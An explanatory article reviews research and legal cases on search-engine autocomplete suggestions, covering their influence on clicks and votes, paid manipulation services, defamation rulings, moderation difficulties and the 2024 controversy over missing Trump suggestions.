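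Suggestions sometimes mislead people. In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, the philosophers Miller and Record give an example from earlier research by White and Marchionini. Some people who typed "first woman in space" followed the suggestion "Ride", for Sally Ride, who was the first American woman in space but not the first woman.

Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" in 2016, which provided a rough test on a larger scale. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found about 10% fewer such searches in the 12 months after the removal than in the 12 months before (cited in Hiemstra, 2020, *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*). The comparison has no control group, so the news or a general loss of interest could explain some or all of the fall. If the removal caused the whole fall, the suggestion had been producing about a tenth of these searches. A search company could measure the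 effect much better by hiding a suggestion from a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half search for it.

### The search suggestion effect

The psychologist Robert Epstein, of the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology (AIBRT) in California, has run experiments on all three claims. He and Robertson had earlier studied the order of search results. In one experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), ranking results to favour one candidate shifted voting preferences by 39.0%. The article lists Lazer and Wilson as co-authors, though AIBRT says Epstein disputes their authorship.

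*The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) extended this work to suggestions. Epstein published a longer paper with different co-authors in *Computers in Human Behavior* in July 2024. The manuscript, which he attached to written testimony for the US Senate (Epstein, 2023), describes five experiments with American voters recruited through Mechanical Turk.

Four of the experiments studied clicks. In the first, 609 people saw lists of four suggestions for the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence, and either picked one or typed their own. "Tim Kaine scandal" and "Mike Pence scandal" received 41.6% of the choices in the lists where they appeared, 5.8 times as many as "office" received in the same positions. Among undecided voters, the ratio was 14.8.

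The second experiment varied the position of "scandal" at random, and people chose it more often when it was higher in the list. This effect could not be isolated in Bing's logs, because search engines are designed to put the suggestions people want at the top. The third experiment compared "suicide" with neutral and positive words that were about as common and as emotionally arousing. "Suicide" had a 45% chance of being clicked, compared with 10% for each of the other words.

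People also preferred bad news about the other side. In the first experiment, liberals chose "Mike Pence scandal" 53.7% of the time and "Tim Kaine scandal" only 22.4%. Conservatives leaned the other way, and did so clearly in the second experiment. People also slant the queries they write themselves. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people about their beliefs on six topics and then had them choose search terms. Scientific American reports that between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic, and gives "caffeine negative effects" as an example. A slanted suggestion may therefore often appeal to someone whose own query would have been slanted too.

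The fourth experiment compared lists of two, four and eight suggestions. The manuscript concludes that four is the best number for steering searches, and notes that Google showed four on computers from 2010 to 2017. By its own figures, though, two works better, since the negative suggestion received 51% of choices in lists of two, 39% in lists of four and 23% in lists of eight. The manuscript settles on four by weighing this decline against a small rise in clicks on suggestions of any kind, but the 51% already accounts for people who typed their own query.

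### From clicks to votes

The fifth experiment tested whether suggestions could change votes. It used the 2010 Australian election, because few Americans had a view on Tony Abbott or Julia Gillard. It worked as follows:

1. Participants read a short paragraph about each candidate and said whom they would vote for.
2. Most of them then saw one candidate's name in a simulated search engine, with four suggestions, and had to click on one. A comparison group went straight to the results.
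3. A positive suggestion led to results that favoured the named candidate, and a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. In the comparison group, the results favoured one candidate or the other.
4. After up to 15 minutes of reading, participants said again whom they would vote for.

The researchers measured the shift as:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before × 100

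If 40 of 80 people supported a candidate before the search and 56 did afterwards, the shift would be 40%, although support would have risen by only 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%.

The 2018 paper and the later manuscript report different participant numbers and results. They appear to describe separate runs, because Epstein and his co-authors submitted a summary of the first run on September 19, 2017, the day data collection for the second began.

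| Suggestions shown | Shift, 661 participants (2018 paper) | Shift, 340 participants (later manuscript) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| Four positive | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% | −7.5% |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% |

One negative suggestion almost cancelled the effect of three positive ones, because it drew more than 40% of the clicks in both runs. Epstein and his co-authors conclude that a search engine could turn an even split among undecided voters into a 90-to-10 split by hiding negative suggestions for only one candidate.

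The later manuscript adds shifts of 39.6% and 48.9% to get a winning margin of 88.5 points, but these shifts come from separate groups of people, one of which saw no suggestions, so the figures don't support a split that large. Starting from an even split, a shift of 48.9% would give a candidate about 74% of the vote. Suppose half the voters looked up this candidate and saw only positive suggestions, while the other half looked up the opponent and saw one negative suggestion among four. On the later figures, the first candidate would win about 74% of the first half and 54% of the second, or 64% overall. That is still a very large effect, but it depends on the conditions of the experiment.

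The most important of these conditions is that the results pages were heavily biased. People who saw no suggestions shifted about as much as people who saw four positive ones, so the results could account for most of the change. No group saw suggestions followed by balanced results. The experiment shows that a suggestion can determine which results someone reads, and that one-sided results can change the vote of someone who knows little about the candidates. It does not show that suggestions change opinions by themselves, or that a real search for a politician's "scandal" leads to pages that all favour the opponent. Participants also had to click on a suggestion, which people do in about 23% of searches, according to an industry estimate cited in the manuscript.

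Epstein told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the measured effect was "likely the upper limit" for real-world use, but argued that repeated exposure would add to it. The manuscript estimates that biased suggestions and results together might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. In a 2018 ProMarket essay, Epstein wrote that Google had likely been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections.

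An experiment in which researchers choose the suggestions and results can show what manipulation could do, but not that Google manipulated them. Showing that would require evidence of a real imbalance and of a decision to favour a candidate. The manuscript leaves open how favouritism in suggestions might arise. Google denies manipulating its products to help or harm any candidate.

Suggestions might also influence people who never click on them. Miller and Record cite the "sleeper effect", in which people discount a message because of its source, then forget the source and find the message more convincing. Someone could dismiss a rumour in a list of suggestions and later remember it as something they had read. The research on this effect concerns persuasion in general, so it makes the risk plausible but doesn't show how often autocomplete has this effect.

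### The feedback loop

In 2012 Bettina Wulff, Germany's former first lady, sued Google for defamation because its suggestions for her name included "escort" and "prostitute". The association was false. Google argued that its suggestions merely reflected what users were interested in.

This defence leaves out the effect of suggestions on searches. Suppose 1,000 people a day type a name and 20 of them mean to look up a rumour. Once the rumour appears as a suggestion, 5% of the other 980 click on it out of curiosity. This raises the number of searches for the rumour from 20 to 69, and a system that ranks suggestions by popularity will keep showing it. Hiemstra calls this a "destructive feedback loop", because clicks from confused or shocked users make the system more likely to repeat the suggestion.

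Courts have often rejected Google's defence. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered the company to stop suggesting "arnaque", meaning "scam", for the training company CNFDI, even though Google said the word came from real searches. AlgorithmWatch reports that in most of the cases it reviewed, judges noted that Google could remove pornographic suggestions when it wanted to. In 2013, in a case separate from Wulff's, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that suggestions could be libellous.

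Outsiders do not know how strongly searches and suggestions reinforce each other. *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (Ha, Kong and Jhaver, 2024) cites evidence that search volume may affect suggestions less than people generally assume, and that some suggestions may not come from earlier searches.

Hiemstra tested a way to avoid the loop by taking suggestions from the clickable text of web links instead of from past searches. The test used 952 queries from AOL's 2006 search log and scored each method by where the right query appeared in its list, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on. After three typed characters, suggestions from past searches averaged 0.135 and those from links 0.066. After two words, past searches averaged 0.354 and links 0.415. Links had the advantage of a much larger pool, with 46 million suggestions against 3.3 million. They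 may also be slower to reflect the news, and people can manipulate them too.

### Paid manipulation

If popularity drives suggestions, faking popularity can put a suggestion on the list. *Game of Missuggestions*, a 2018 study by Wang, Mi and colleagues, describes services that sell this. A client names the text that people will type and the suggestion that should appear, and the service floods the search engine with matching queries. One service, iXiala, gave its users code to put on their websites, which made every visitor's browser send such queries in the background. The researchers found the code on about 10,000 sites.

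To measure how common manipulated suggestions were, the researchers collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo by querying the engines recursively from a set of starting terms. One program compared the meaning and grammar of each query and its suggestion, and picked out about a million unusual pairs, such as "what is content delivery network" and the brand name "kajabi". A second program checked the search results for those pairs. The researchers found more than 383,000 manipulated suggestions, including at least 0.48% of all the suggestions collected from Google. At least a fifth of the manipulated suggestions promoted things like gambling and malware. Manipulated suggestions typically lasted 34 days.

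In tests, about 96% of the suggestions the programs flagged were manipulated, but the researchers had only 150 confirmed cases to learn from and no access to search logs. They estimated that a client earned an average of $95 a month per keyword, but they based this on assumed click rates. The existence of a market shows that businesses expect clicks, but this is weaker evidence than a count of clicks.

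Suggestions for rare queries are easier to manipulate, because a few people can outnumber everyone else who searches for them. Miller and Record describe an Israeli defamation case in which the plaintiff's lawyers got Google to suggest "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name. The lawyers said they could just as easily have made it "takes bribe". Auditors who crawl several steps from a root query reach many rare queries, where a suggestion may reflect one campaign instead of public interest.

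### Removing harmful suggestions

Miller and Record argue that search companies should remove three kinds of suggestions: those produced by organised attacks, those that spread damaging stereotypes, and those that link a named person to something bad. They place the responsibility on the company because searchers do not coordinate with each other and may have innocent reasons for a search, such as looking up a prejudice to find out who holds it. However, removing suggestions can also hide views that rarely appear in the mainstream media.

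Identifying suggestions to remove is harder than stating the rule for removing them. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, writing from inside Microsoft, explain in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020) that there is no standard definition of a problematic suggestion, and that even the legal definition of hate speech differs between countries. A list of banned words would catch insults but miss "bipolar disorder is fake" or "girls are bad at math".

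Companies learn about bad suggestions from user reports and from red teams, workers who search for weaknesses before the public finds them. Reports usually get a specific suggestion removed quickly, but only after people have seen it. Reports also tend to miss cases that require local or cultural knowledge. The companies keep their methods secret so that manipulators cannot work around them.

The results vary between engines. In June 2020 AlgorithmWatch collected 5,365 suggestions from four search engines for seven individuals and five groups, and found almost one slanderous suggestion per query. Yahoo had by far the most inappropriate suggestions. It also produced most of the offensive stereotypes in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, which covered 274 social groups. None of the three engines in that study returned stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, which suggests that they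 filtered suggestions about these groups more strictly.

### The missing Trump suggestions of 2024

A filter can also remove something that people have good reason to look up. On July 28, 2024, two weeks after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, users of X posted screenshots of Google's suggestions for "assassination attempt on", which included Ronald Reagan but not Trump. Another screenshot showed "president donald" leading to "president donald duck" and "president donald regan". Roytburg (2024) reported in *Google responds to Elon Musk’s accusations of a ‘search ban’ on Trump* that Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. were among those who accused Google of interfering in the election. Senator Marshall (2024) called the omission censorship in a letter to Google's chief executive, and in September he took the matter to the leaders of a Senate committee.

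In an Associated Press fact check published by ABC News, *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024), Google said that automatic protections against suggestions about political violence were responsible for the missing suggestions, and that nobody had removed them by hand. Its systems were already out of date before the shooting, so they treated it as a hypothetical event. By July 30, "attempted assassination of" brought up Trump's name, but adding "tr" made it disappear again. That day, "president donald" also began to bring up Trump, after what Google called improvements to keep its predictions up to date. A violence filter does not explain why that search had not brought up his name before.

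The fact-checking service VERIFY tried the same kind of query with other names, and KHOU reported that Google did not suggest "Biden assassination attempt" or "Harris assassination attempt" either. This result fits Google's account, but the test is weak because far fewer people had reason to search for those phrases. Full searches about the shooting returned plenty of relevant results throughout.

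Two specialists interviewed for the fact check, Michael Ekstrand and Thorsten Joachims, considered an innocent explanation plausible. Joachims said an engine may average searches over a long period, so even a huge news story takes time to appear. Both said it would be extremely difficult to prove bias from outside. It would take far more than a few searches, and collecting the data could trigger Google's defences against automated requests. The accusers had only scattered examples, as in the 2016 dispute over Clinton.

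### Stereotypes on YouTube and what users want

Ha, Kong and Jhaver's YouTube audit, published in *New Media & Society* in 2025, extended this research to video search. In July and August 2023, a program typed 84 phrases for each of four racial groups, such as "are Asian people" and "Black women can", into YouTube without logging in. The researchers repeated the collection three times from five US states and found little difference between places or dates. They ended up with 241 unique suggestions.

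The researchers looked at about ten of the videos each suggestion led to in order to interpret it. "When an asian is kidnapped" reads like a threat or a cruel joke, but it led to comedy by an Asian creator. Other suggestions had no clear connection to the videos, and the researchers suspected these came from what users had searched for. They found old stereotypes and tension between groups, but also suggestions that reflected resistance to racism. An audit of the text alone would have missed some of this. The researchers did not measure how viewers reacted, so their concern that suggestions reinforce racist ideas remains an interpretation.

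For a study published in 2026, Jhaver interviewed 20 regular users of search engines. They broadly agreed that companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They found it much harder to distinguish poor information from an unpopular view. Many had lost confidence in how search companies handle this.

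All 20 participants said the tools for reporting a suggestion were hard to find. They wanted to know what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion. They also often asked for personal filters that would block certain words from their own suggestions without removing them for everyone else.
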